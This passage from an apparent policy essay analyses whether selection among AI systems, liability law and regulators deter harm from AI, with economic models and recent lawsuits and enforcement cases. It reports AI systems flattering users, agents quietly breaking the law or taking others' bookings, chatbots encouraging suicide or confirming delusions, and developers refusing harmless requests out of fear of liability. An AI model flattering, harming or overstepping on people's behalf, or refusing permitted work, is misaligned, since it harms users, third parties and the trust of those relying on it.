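Lo and Zhao also calculate how accurately people must tell helpful systems from self-serving ones. In their model, a helpful system gives up a share *c* of the resources it could have used to spread. People reward helpful systems with probability *s*, but by mistake they also reward self-serving ones with probability 1 − *s*. A helpful system is therefore more likely to get the reward by 2*s* − 1. If *B* is the size of the reward, as a share of a system's normal output, selection favours fully helpful systems when

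(2*s* − 1) × *B* ≥ *c*.

If a system loses 10% by helping and people judge correctly 90% of the time, a reward of 12.5% is enough. If they judge correctly 60% of the time, the reward has to be 50%. If people are only guessing, no reward is large enough, because self-serving systems get it just as often.

Even without such rewards, helping people can benefit an AI system as a kind of insurance. All copies of a model can fail together, for example because of a shared fault, and people may then choose to restore the systems that helped them. The last two columns of the table use Lo and Zhao's formula to give the share of helpful behaviour that selection would favour, depending on whether systems can also recover by themselves. They assume that helping puts a system at a 10% disadvantage and that such a failure happens in 5% of generations.

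| How often people judge correctly | Reward needed for fully helpful systems | Helpful share without rewards, no self-recovery | Helpful share without rewards, self-recovery 20% as effective as human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 12.5% | 38% | 14% |
| 80% | 16.7% | 18% | 0% |
| 70% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | No reward is enough | 0% | 0% |

In this example, people who judge correctly 70% of the time have no effect on how helpful AI is without rewards, though they might think they are keeping it helpful. Systems that need people less also have less reason to help them. The exact percentages depend on the assumed costs and risks, which no one has measured for real AI systems.

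Accurate judgment also takes work. If one person tests systems carefully and everyone benefits equally from the better systems that result, the others gain just as much without doing the work. In the model, careful people then leave fewer descendants and eventually disappear. That would take many human generations, but the incentive to let somebody else do the checking takes effect immediately. Careful judgment can survive if the people who practise it are numerous enough at the start and keep enough of the benefit. A bank that tests an agent before trusting it with accounts keeps much of the benefit, while a person who reports false political posts keeps very little.

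Selection among AI systems therefore protects people best when those who choose a system can see the harm it does and would suffer from it. The bank meets both conditions if the agent corrupts its records, and the household robot's owner meets them after the stabbing. ChatGPT's users were harmed by flattery but could not easily see it in a single answer, so selection favored flattery until OpenAI looked at more than their ratings. A company whose agent quietly breaks the law may know this and keep the agent anyway, just as drivers return to a garage that passes polluting cars in emissions tests. The man whose agent allegedly took somebody else's place in a fitness class got what he had asked for. He would have a selfish reason to choose a different agent only if he, or the company that sold it to him, had to pay compensation for what it did.

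## How liability is meant to deter, and whether it does

Liability law can give a developer a selfish reason to prevent harm by making it pay for the harm its systems do. If the damages always equal the harm, a company that cares only about profit will take every precaution that prevents more harm than it costs. Few economists dispute this reasoning, but after decades of research they still disagree about whether liability makes people safer in practice.

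### What a precaution is worth to a developer

Suppose a developer is rich enough to pay for any harm it might cause. It can spend $50 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $2 billion harm from 5% to 1%. The precaution reduces the expected harm by $80 million, from $100 million to $20 million, so it is worth taking. If the developer always has to pay for the harm, its expected liability falls by the same $80 million, so it takes the precaution.

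If only half of such harms lead to payment, the precaution saves the developer only $40 million, less than it costs, so the developer skips it and the public bears the risk. Doubling the damages restores the incentive. In general, if one harm in *n* leads to payment, damages have to be *n* times the harm.

This is the usual economic argument for punitive damages, but *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, by the economist Viscusi (2012), objects that actual awards bear little relation to it. By 2008, American courts had made 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million, and the amounts varied so much that a firm could hardly use them to decide how safe a design should be. The US Supreme Court has also generally limited punitive damages to nine times the actual damages (Rubin and Shepherd, *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, 2007). With ordinary compensation, the most a firm would generally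 pay is ten times the harm, which is too little if fewer than one harm in ten leads to payment.

Delay also weakens the incentive. At an interest rate of 5%, a saving of $80 million ten years from now is worth about $49 million today, slightly less than the precaution costs.

The chemical company DuPont released PFOA, a toxic chemical, for six decades. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) examines why lawsuits, regulation and concern for its reputation all failed to stop it, using internal documents to reconstruct the costs and benefits as managers could have seen them. According to *Is Pollution Value Maximizing?* (2017), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, even managers who foresaw every later legal cost would have chosen to pollute if they put the chance of getting caught below 19%. The long wait between the decision and the payments was a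 large part of the reason. The case shows that polluting can be a profitable bet even for a company that eventually pays heavy damages, but we can't infer how often liability fails from a single, unusually bad case.

### What negligence and strict liability make a developer weigh

The calculation so far assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a developer who took reasonable care owes no damages, so the result depends on what the court counts as reasonable care. The table shows the developer's total expected cost, including the $50 million for the precaution, if every valid claim leads to payment.

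| Liability rule | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 million | $70 million |
| Negligence, if the court expects the precaution | $100 million | $50 million |
| Negligence, if the court does not expect it | $0 | $50 million |

If the court expects the precaution, negligence gives the developer a stronger incentive than strict liability does, because a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the harm happens. Under negligence, the precaution pays for itself if at least half of harms lead to payment, compared with at least 62.5% under strict liability.

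Under a negligence rule, a developer has no reason to take a precaution that the court does not know about or thinks excessive. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones. Customers and regulators may overlook the shield because they don't know how much it helps, and so may a court. Hanson argues for strict liability partly because it leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which usually knows most about its own system.

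The rules also differ in how they treat the risk that remains after every reasonable precaution. In the example, that risk is a 1% chance of a $2 billion harm, or $20 million in expected harm. If the product would earn $10 million after the cost of the precaution, a developer under negligence releases it and leaves other people to bear the $20 million in expected harm. A developer under strict liability would lose $10 million on average, so it does not release the product. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns that, because AI may benefit many people who never pay the developer, a company that is liable for all the harm may hold back a system that would leave society better off.

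Negligence liability can also discourage a developer from looking for danger, because if a test reveals a risk, a victim's lawyer can use the record to show that the company knew. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require developers to investigate and document risks, count such records as evidence of care, or apply strict liability to certain risks. As Viscusi points out, strict liability gives users less reason to be careful if the manufacturer pays for every accident, so economists usually recommend combining it with a defence against claims by careless users.

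Neither rule corrects a developer's mistaken beliefs. If several companies have equally dangerous systems, the one that most underestimates the danger expects to pay the least in damages, so it is the most eager to release. Van der Merwe and colleagues regard this as a strong reason for regulators to require some precautions from every company, whatever it thinks of its own risks.

### Where a claim against an AI developer can fail

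Every stage at which a claim can fail reduces the damages a developer can expect to pay. If victims trace half of all harms to the developer, sue over half of those and win half of their cases, one harm in eight leads to payment. The $50 million precaution then saves the developer $10 million in expected damages.

Victims may find it hard to prove causation. Someone whose bank password was stolen with the help of an AI system might never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. A victim who does know has to show that the developer's conduct led to the model's behaviour and that this behaviour led to the injury. Other companies may also have modified the model or built the product around it, which can make this harder to show.

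Under the American test that Polinsky and Shavell describe, a victim who blames a product's design must usually prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks at a reasonable cost. An engineer can fit a shield to a lawnmower and show the jury the result. It is much harder to show that different training would have prevented one harmful answer without making the model worse at other things, and the victim may need the developer's own data to try. A court may also decide that a chatbot isn't a product. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts had decided few cases on this question as of 2024, but they mostly seemed to treat software as a product only when it was part of a physical object. A household robot would qualify, but the model that controls it might not if it ran on a website.

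If a user deliberately misuses a system, the developer can argue that the user alone is responsible. Courts now tend to accept this argument only if the developer could not have foreseen the misuse. AI companies have publicly warned about cyberattacks and other crimes, so it is hard for them to call such crimes unforeseeable. But foreseeability is a flexible idea, and some courts have protected gun manufacturers even when the misuse was plainly foreseeable. A developer could therefore be liable in one American state but not in another for the same kind of attack.

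Contracts mostly affect claims by customers. A developer's terms of use may limit what a user can recover, but they do not bind people who never agreed to them, and the developer owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk. Customers who lose legal protection through a waiver can at least take their business elsewhere.

Many claims are too small to be worth bringing. Polinsky and Shavell report that for every dollar that victims of product accidents receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Nobody will hire a lawyer over losing a $20 place in a fitness class. If AI agents took such places from a million people, the harm would be $20 million and the developer might pay nothing. Victims can sometimes combine their claims in a class action, as in a settlement over diet drugs that covered about six million users. By 2010 class actions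 had become harder to bring in the United States, though victims had other ways to combine claims. Combining claims does not help when nobody has an injury that a court would recognise, as may happen when AI-written falsehoods influence an election.

### Evidence that liability adds little

Researchers usually test whether liability deters by studying what happens after the law changes. If liability makes people careful, reducing it should lead to more accidents. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) examined the main reviews of such studies and found conclusive evidence for or against deterrence in only one field.

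Research on car accidents is almost evenly divided on whether liability deters. Under no-fault insurance, an injured person claims from an insurer, and the driver who caused the accident no longer has to pay for at least some of the harm. Six studies found that fatal accidents increased by 2% to 15% under this system, and five found no effect.

The exception is the liability of company directors to their shareholders. Directors with insurance against shareholders' lawsuits are more likely to overpay when buying other companies, and their firms more often have to correct their published earnings. This suggests managers do respond to personal liability, but the victims in these cases are investors, as they were in the accounting frauds that markets punished heavily.

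Polinsky and Shavell are more sceptical than van Rooij and Brownlee about products that sell widely. They discuss three industries in which lawsuits increased sharply:

- Makers of light aircraft spent $24 million on claims and legal defence in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling for years, and it fell more slowly once liability increased.
- For motor vehicles, a statistical study of the years 1950 to 1988 found practically no effect on deaths. Case studies of five safety problems found that concern for reputation and pressure from regulators were the main reasons for improvements, though lawsuits may have brought some of them sooner.
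- Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

One argument is that lawsuits did little to improve safety because customers and regulators were already demanding it. National trends are weak evidence for this, however, because regulations and technology were changing during the same years, and nobody can observe how many accidents there would have been without the lawsuits.

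Rubin and Shepherd argue that liability can cause deaths, because it raises the price of medicines, safety equipment and medical care, so people buy less of them, and because it may drive doctors away. Liability could also raise the price of an AI tool that warns hospitals about dangerous combinations of drugs, so that fewer hospitals buy it. Rubin and Shepherd compared accidental deaths other than road deaths in American states between 1981 and 2000. Four kinds of reform that limited liability were associated with fewer deaths. Another kind, which reduces what an injurer pays when the victim has insurance, was associated with more. Overall, they estimate that the reforms were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths.

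That number depends heavily on the assumption that deaths in different states would otherwise have followed parallel paths. Rubin and Shepherd also ran their analysis with a separate long-term trend for each state. The table converts their estimates into percentages.

| Reform | Change in accidental deaths, main analysis | Change with separate state trends |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on damages for pain and suffering | −3.5% | −2.2% |
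| Stricter proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9% |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1% |
| Less interest on damages | −4.9% | −1.7% |
| Victim's insurance payments deducted from damages | +4.7% | +3.6% |
| Jury may hear about victim's insurance | +2.4% | −1.2% |

In the second analysis, only the increase in deaths after insurance deductions is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That reform can leave an injurer with nothing to pay, so the most robust result in the table fits the theory that liability deters. Separate trends can hide an effect that builds up gradually, so the other reforms may still have had an effect. But this analysis makes the 24,000 figure a poor basis for claiming that reducing liability saves lives.

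### Evidence that liability deters

*The Efficacy of the Tort System and Its Alternatives* (Dewees and Trebilcock, 1992) compared five kinds of accident and concluded that deterrence seemed strongest for car accidents and weakest for environmental harm, with mixed evidence on medical errors and products. Even the car studies in that review are inconclusive, according to van Rooij and Brownlee. The ranking is consistent with the idea that liability works best when victims can go to court easily, the rules are clear and damages cover the full harm. A crash victim usually knows at once whom to sue, whereas pollution may make people ill years later and far away.

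Hospitals provide some of the best recent evidence. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries to patients became more common after states limited damages for pain and suffering. An earlier version of the study compared five states that introduced limits between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not, and found an increase of 10% to 15%. Deaths did not measurably rise, and safety declined gradually, so studies that counted only deaths or ended soon after the limits took effect could have missed the change.

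The result is surprising because doctors pay little of the cost of their mistakes. In a 2015 review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom noted that only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue. Most doctors carry insurance, and their premiums usually don't depend on their own record. Engstrom also noted that the study's injury figures came from hospital billing records, which miss some injuries, and that something else might have made hospitals in the five states less safe.

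Most other studies of hospitals have not found this. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that limits on damages generally do not make patients worse off. Besides Zabinski and Black, the exceptions they found include Cotet (2012), who found more deaths from medical and surgical complications with limits on damages, and Currie and MacLeod (2008), who found more complications in childbirth. Van Rooij and Brownlee's review misreports the childbirth result as a fall in complications, so it slightly understates the evidence for deterrence.

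Some American military patients cannot sue their doctors, so they are a useful comparison with patients who can. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite research by Frakes and Gruber in which doctors ordered fewer diagnostic procedures for the patients who could not sue and spent less on their hospital care, with no detectable harm to mothers or babies. The threat of lawsuits had apparently changed what doctors did without making births safer. But Courtemanche and Garuccio caution that such a study may find no effect because its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large one.

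The standard of care that the law requires may matter more than the amount of damages. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena estimate from limits on damages that the current system plays "at most a modest role" in improving care. But when states raised the standard expected of doctors in court, preventable complications and injuries to mothers fell in areas where care had been poor, while care did not measurably change in areas where it was already good.

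Medical device makers are a closer comparison to AI developers than doctors are. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that companies introduced far fewer new devices while facing lawsuits, and that the devices they introduced afterwards had fewer and less severe adverse events. The slowdown was temporary and affected only the kinds of device involved in the lawsuits. Sued companies also appeared to put more resources into safety technology, so the improvement probably did not come only from dropping risky products.

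Shareholder lawsuits can also affect product safety, as they might have at Boeing after the problems with its 737 Max. Hoffmann, Cheong and colleagues (2024) found in *The Boeing Lesson* that companies were less likely to recall products after American states made it harder for shareholders to sue managers. According to The Conversation's *Sue me if you can*, customers were therefore exposed to potentially dangerous products for longer. But shareholders sue over losses to the company, so their lawsuits are unlikely to protect outsiders whose injuries cost the company nothing.

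### What the mixed record means for AI

The many studies that found no effect do not show that AI developers would ignore a large and likely penalty, because most of them measured what happened when legislators reduced damages in a system where few victims were paid anyway. Suppose the developer with the $50 million precaution had to pay for only 2% of the harm it caused, roughly the share of negligently injured patients who sue. The precaution would save it $1.6 million in damages. Halving damages would reduce the saving to $0.8 million and doubling them would raise it to $3.2 million, so the developer would skip the precaution in all three cases. A researcher who studied the change in damages would find no effect, even though the developer would take the precaution if it had to pay for all the harm.

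This reasoning suggests making payment more likely before making it larger. Research on crime supports this. The certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and punishment seems to deter only once its likelihood passes about 25% to 40%, depending on the crime. Van Rooij and Brownlee also describe a laboratory game in which students could claim damages from players who harmed them. Cooperation kept deteriorating under ordinary compensation, and improved only when compensation was likely enough or damages were three times the harm. Students playing for small sums are a poor model of a company. For AI, better records of what systems do would make payment more likely, because victims could trace a harm to its source.

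Polinsky and Shavell's scepticism about liability applies to only some AI harms. They argue that courts add little when customers and regulators are already watching a product closely. Popular chatbots do get attention from customers and journalists, but Polinsky and Shavell had in mind products such as new drugs, which must pass several phases of trials before they can be sold. They also explicitly exclude harm to strangers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill. Their argument therefore weakens the case for liability when a chatbot gives its own user bad advice, but not when an agent defrauds somebody else.

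Unfortunately, outsiders are also the people for whom tort law has worked least well. An AI-enabled fraud with thousands of scattered victims is more like pollution than a car crash. Dewees and Trebilcock credit regulation with notable successes against environmental harm, although sometimes at excessive cost. For injuries at work, they found that employers' contributions to compensation schemes seemed to deter better than lawsuits did. Liability might deter AI developers better for accidents that are easy to see and trace, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian.

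Liability could also discourage useful products. Viscusi and Michael Moore found that moderate liability costs went together with more spending on research and new products, and very high costs with less. Industries with rapid technological change also had higher liability costs relative to their sales. Viscusi concludes that courts are biased against new technology, but new products may cause more accidents, or accidents that manufacturers haven't yet learned to prevent.

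Finally, managers respond to the penalty they expect, which may differ from the one a court would impose. Doctors in Texas knew less about the law than doctors in Denmark, but they feared lawsuits far more and ordered more unnecessary care to protect themselves. An AI developer that is equally afraid and equally unsure of what courts require might try to protect itself by adding warnings that nobody reads and refusing harmless requests, which would not make its users safer.

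## What courts and regulators have done to AI developers

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, is the clearest case so far of an AI developer that hurt somebody and lost its business. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then began to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

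Twenty-two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. The department said the cars were unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay still after such a crash. The chief executive resigned, and about a quarter of the staff lost their jobs. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

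Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety agency and $500,000 to avoid prosecution for filing a false report. These fines total about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of what General Motors had spent on Cruise. Fortune reported that the injured woman received between $8 million and $12 million. Losing its permit did Cruise far more damage, because its competitor Waymo kept its permit and was selling more than 150,000 rides a week by late 2024.

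The crash victim was not a customer, so Cruise's passengers had little reason to punish the company. The state could punish it because Cruise needed a state permit to operate. General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding for its decision to give up on robotaxis, and it might have done so even without the crash. Cruise might also have kept its permit if it had been more candid. American chatbot developers need no such permit, so people harmed by a chatbot mostly have to sue.

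### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to AI versions of fictional characters and celebrities. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after becoming attached to one of its chatbots. She also sued Google, which had a large licensing deal with Character.AI.

Character.AI argued that its chatbot's words were free speech. *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026) reports that a federal judge rejected this defence at an early stage and let Garcia bring product-liability claims over the app's design. The parties then settled on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, by March 2026, Garcia's was the only one of several suits against Character.AI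 to have been settled.

In November 2025, Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat, the feature at the centre of the lawsuits. On October 12, 2026, it filed for bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) links to the site's earlier report that the company cited high costs and potential litigation. The company still had many users, with state attorneys general counting more than 20 million a month.

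By November 2026, Character.AI had lost nearly all its value. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology and hire its founders. UA.News' *У США 42 генпрокурори просять виключити чати дітей із продажу платформи*, a summary of a Fortune report, describes the November 2026 offers. One buyer would pay $10 million in cash and take over some debts, and Disney would pay up to $20 million for a permanent licence to Character.AI's intellectual property. The two sums total about 1% of Google's payment.

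This looks like selection, but it reached the people responsible late. The founders had left and early investors had collected their money two months before Garcia sued. The remaining company was close to judgment-proof (having too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause). Bankruptcy also halts most private lawsuits against a company. Garcia could sue Google as well, but few victims of a failing start-up have such a rich second defendant.

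When an AI developer goes bankrupt, its product may survive but lose its safeguards. Forty attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that Character.AI's limits for minors were voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The prospective buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had registered as a company one day before Character.AI chose it. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the buyer's financial backer secret, and the draft contract did not require the buyer to maintain existing privacy protections. The sale would include private conversations from about 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

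By then 42 attorneys general had objected, asking the court at least to exclude the minors' conversations from the sale. Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* reports that the court appointed an ombudsman to review what would happen to users' data before an auction planned for December 1. Officials had some influence over the sale, but they were trying to preserve safeguards that no law had required.

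### The suits against OpenAI and Google

OpenAI can afford to fight in court for much longer. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company on August 26, 2025. They brought claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

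OpenAI replied in its filing that the boy had misused the product. Its terms of service forbid asking for advice about suicide, and it said his suicidal thoughts had begun at age 11, years before he used ChatGPT (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). Frances and colleagues expect developers to argue more generally that heavy chatbot use is a symptom of mental illness, not its cause.

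That defence will be harder to use against the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father alleges in the complaint that Mathias had no history of mental-health problems before his conversations with ChatGPT, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. Tech Justice Law (2026) helped to bring the case in California in October, along with suits by two adults who say ChatGPT made them psychotic.

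These suits have moved slowly. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped 12 of them and paused them until the courts assigned a trial judge (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) counts more than 20 suits pending by June. On December 1 the families were still fighting over whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible at all, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

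A court can act much faster when someone is in immediate danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Within about a week a judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and hand over his chat logs, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. Her lawyer said OpenAI had refused to act for months.

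Some victims never used ChatGPT. Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, was killed by her son, who then killed himself. Her heirs sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusions about her (Fortune (2025)). The son's estate sued separately. OpenAI tried to stop the second suit because of the first, but a federal judge let both continue. He reasoned that a design that encourages users to harm themselves does not necessarily encourage them to harm others (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). A developer may therefore face separate claims over the same conversations, one for harm to the user and another for harm to a third party.

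Victims of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, and families of the dead, are also suing OpenAI. They never accepted its terms of service, so the company needs other defences. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and on November 25 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended versions too (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

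Google faces fewer suits over its own chatbot. In November 2026 parents in North Carolina sued it because their 13-year-old daughter had spent months discussing suicide with Google's AI tools on a laptop from her school. Neither she nor her parents had chosen the product. Google's operating system ran on 58% of the tablets shipped to American schools in the previous year (Love, 2026, *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*), so a dissatisfied family cannot easily switch to another company's product.

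Developers did change their products while these cases were pending.

| Change | What came before it | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI bans minors from open-ended chat (November 2025) | Garcia's suit and state investigations | Voluntary; a new owner could reverse it |
| OpenAI adds parental controls and stops ChatGPT discussing suicide with minors (autumn 2025) | The Raine suit | OpenAI relaxed some mental-health restrictions a month later |
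| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from its consumer app (February 2026) | Many suits over that model | OpenAI said few people still used it |
| OpenAI agrees new policies for working with Canadian police (early 2026) | A mass shooting by a suspect whose account it had flagged but not reported | Covers threats of violence in Canada |
| Google turns AI tools off by default for school accounts (November 2026) | Criticism from parents and schools | Schools that want Google Search back must accept its AI features |

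The Raine case is the strongest evidence that lawsuits caused any of these changes. OpenAI published its plans for better safeguards on the day Raine's parents sued, and Thubron describes the later restrictions as a result of the suit. But the case was also front-page news, so fear of bad publicity may have mattered as much as fear of damages. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died the day before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Her parents allege that the model planned how she should stop taking her medication.

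The Wans and the Raines both argue in their complaints that OpenAI protects copyright more strictly than safety. The Raines say the company blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. The Wans cite OpenAI's published rules for its models, under which users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text but can override guidance on medical advice.

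If the families are right, one explanation is that copyright owners are far more likely to get paid. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work deliberately copied, and the owner need not prove a loss. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for its use of pirated books. The settlement had preliminary approval when Bloomberg Government published *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025). The sum was about 30% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time, but less than 1% of its $183 billion valuation. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, but Claude stayed on sale and kept growing because the judge had already ruled that training a model on books was lawful.

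The wrongful-death suits are cheap by comparison. If OpenAI settled 20 of them for $10 million each, about what Cruise reportedly paid, it would pay $200 million, or about 1.5% of its 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. That would not put OpenAI at a disadvantage against a more careful rival, though the same money could pay for a good deal of testing.

### State attorneys general

States can seek much larger sums than individual families can. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, after opening a criminal investigation into the Florida State shooting. Stan puts the possible penalties in the billions. A penalty of $5 billion would be more than a third of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, but about 0.6% of its $852 billion valuation in March 2026.

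Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Investors can cover a company's fine, but they may be less willing to cover its chief executive's. The evidence that liability deters is strongest for company directors.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, mostly accusing it of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints describe a façade of safety that included OpenAI's nonprofit status, a broken promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for the app. The complaints also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

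A state that sues an AI company for misleading consumers usually doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused any particular suicide, which is the hardest problem in the suits over deaths. Earlier that year, juries had found against Meta and YouTube over harm to young users, and the new complaints follow much the same approach. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) note in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that each state sued in its own courts without waiting for federal AI rules. OpenAI therefore has to defend similar claims in nine states, including Florida, and may lose in some and win in others.

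One drawback is that a developer can avoid making false claims about safety by saying less, without making anything safer. Florida has also used OpenAI's candour against it, in a September motion asking a court to temporarily stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that the motion quotes OpenAI's disclosures about the Hugging Face break-in and Altman's calls for the industry to slow down. Other executives may conclude that it is safer not to say such things.

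The order Florida wants would work more like the suspension of Cruise's permit than like a fine. It would also stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged (WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026)). Three days before the filing, OpenAI had announced that it was pausing the training of its most capable models. The pause, which ended on October 1, followed a security incident at the company and was not a result of Florida's filing.

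Florida won an early procedural fight in its suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman when a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The federal government may still limit what states can do. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* describes a December 2025 order by President Trump that seeks a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI in place of different rules in 50 states.

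### Grok and the investors

Many governments responded quickly to the near-nude images of real people that xAI's Grok produced in January 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, then restored access after they were promised better safeguards. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened investigations of X, where many of the images appeared. French prosecutors searched X's Paris office.

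British and EU regulators can impose much larger penalties, relative to revenue, than those in most American cases. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the European Commission can fine it up to 6% under the EU's law on online platforms. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for other breaches, including misleading verification badges.

xAI announced on January 6 that it had raised $20 billion, more than 140 times the Commission's fine. On February 2, before any regulator had fined xAI over the images, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. These figures are only limited evidence that the scandal didn't deter investors, because they had probably agreed to the funding before it grew, and Musk controlled both sides of the SpaceX deal. Still, the investigations didn't stop xAI from getting the money it needed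 to keep competing, and Grok's share of American users rose that month.

X's restrictions did not at first cover the separate Grok chatbot. When Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI over fake images of her, the company sued her in turn, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her case in Texas.

### Federal investigators, legislators and the European Union

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, has been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI since the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The subpoenas demanded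 information and did not accuse either company of breaking the law.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company disobeys. These orders can be severe. In 2021, one required the photo app Everalbum to delete the face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. But the FTC can also cancel its orders. In December 2025 it cancelled one against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews in bulk, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. A developer has less reason to fear an order if it expects a more lenient administration to cancel it.

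On September 30, 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced AI. They argued that liability would give developers more incentive to prevent cyberattacks by their agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal liability could deter a manager who regards damages as a cost of business, but only if Congress passed a law.

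California and New York have passed safety laws for the most advanced models. The penalties are small. California's law, for example, allows at most $1 million per violation, which OpenAI took in every 40 minutes in 2025. These laws may do more by making developers publish safety plans and report incidents than by fining them, since victims and attorneys general can then use the information.

The European Union has gone further on liability. Its new product liability directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a point OpenAI disputes in Florida. The directive imposes strict liability for defects, so a victim has to prove only the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either one when it is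 likely. Courts can also order the developer to disclose evidence.

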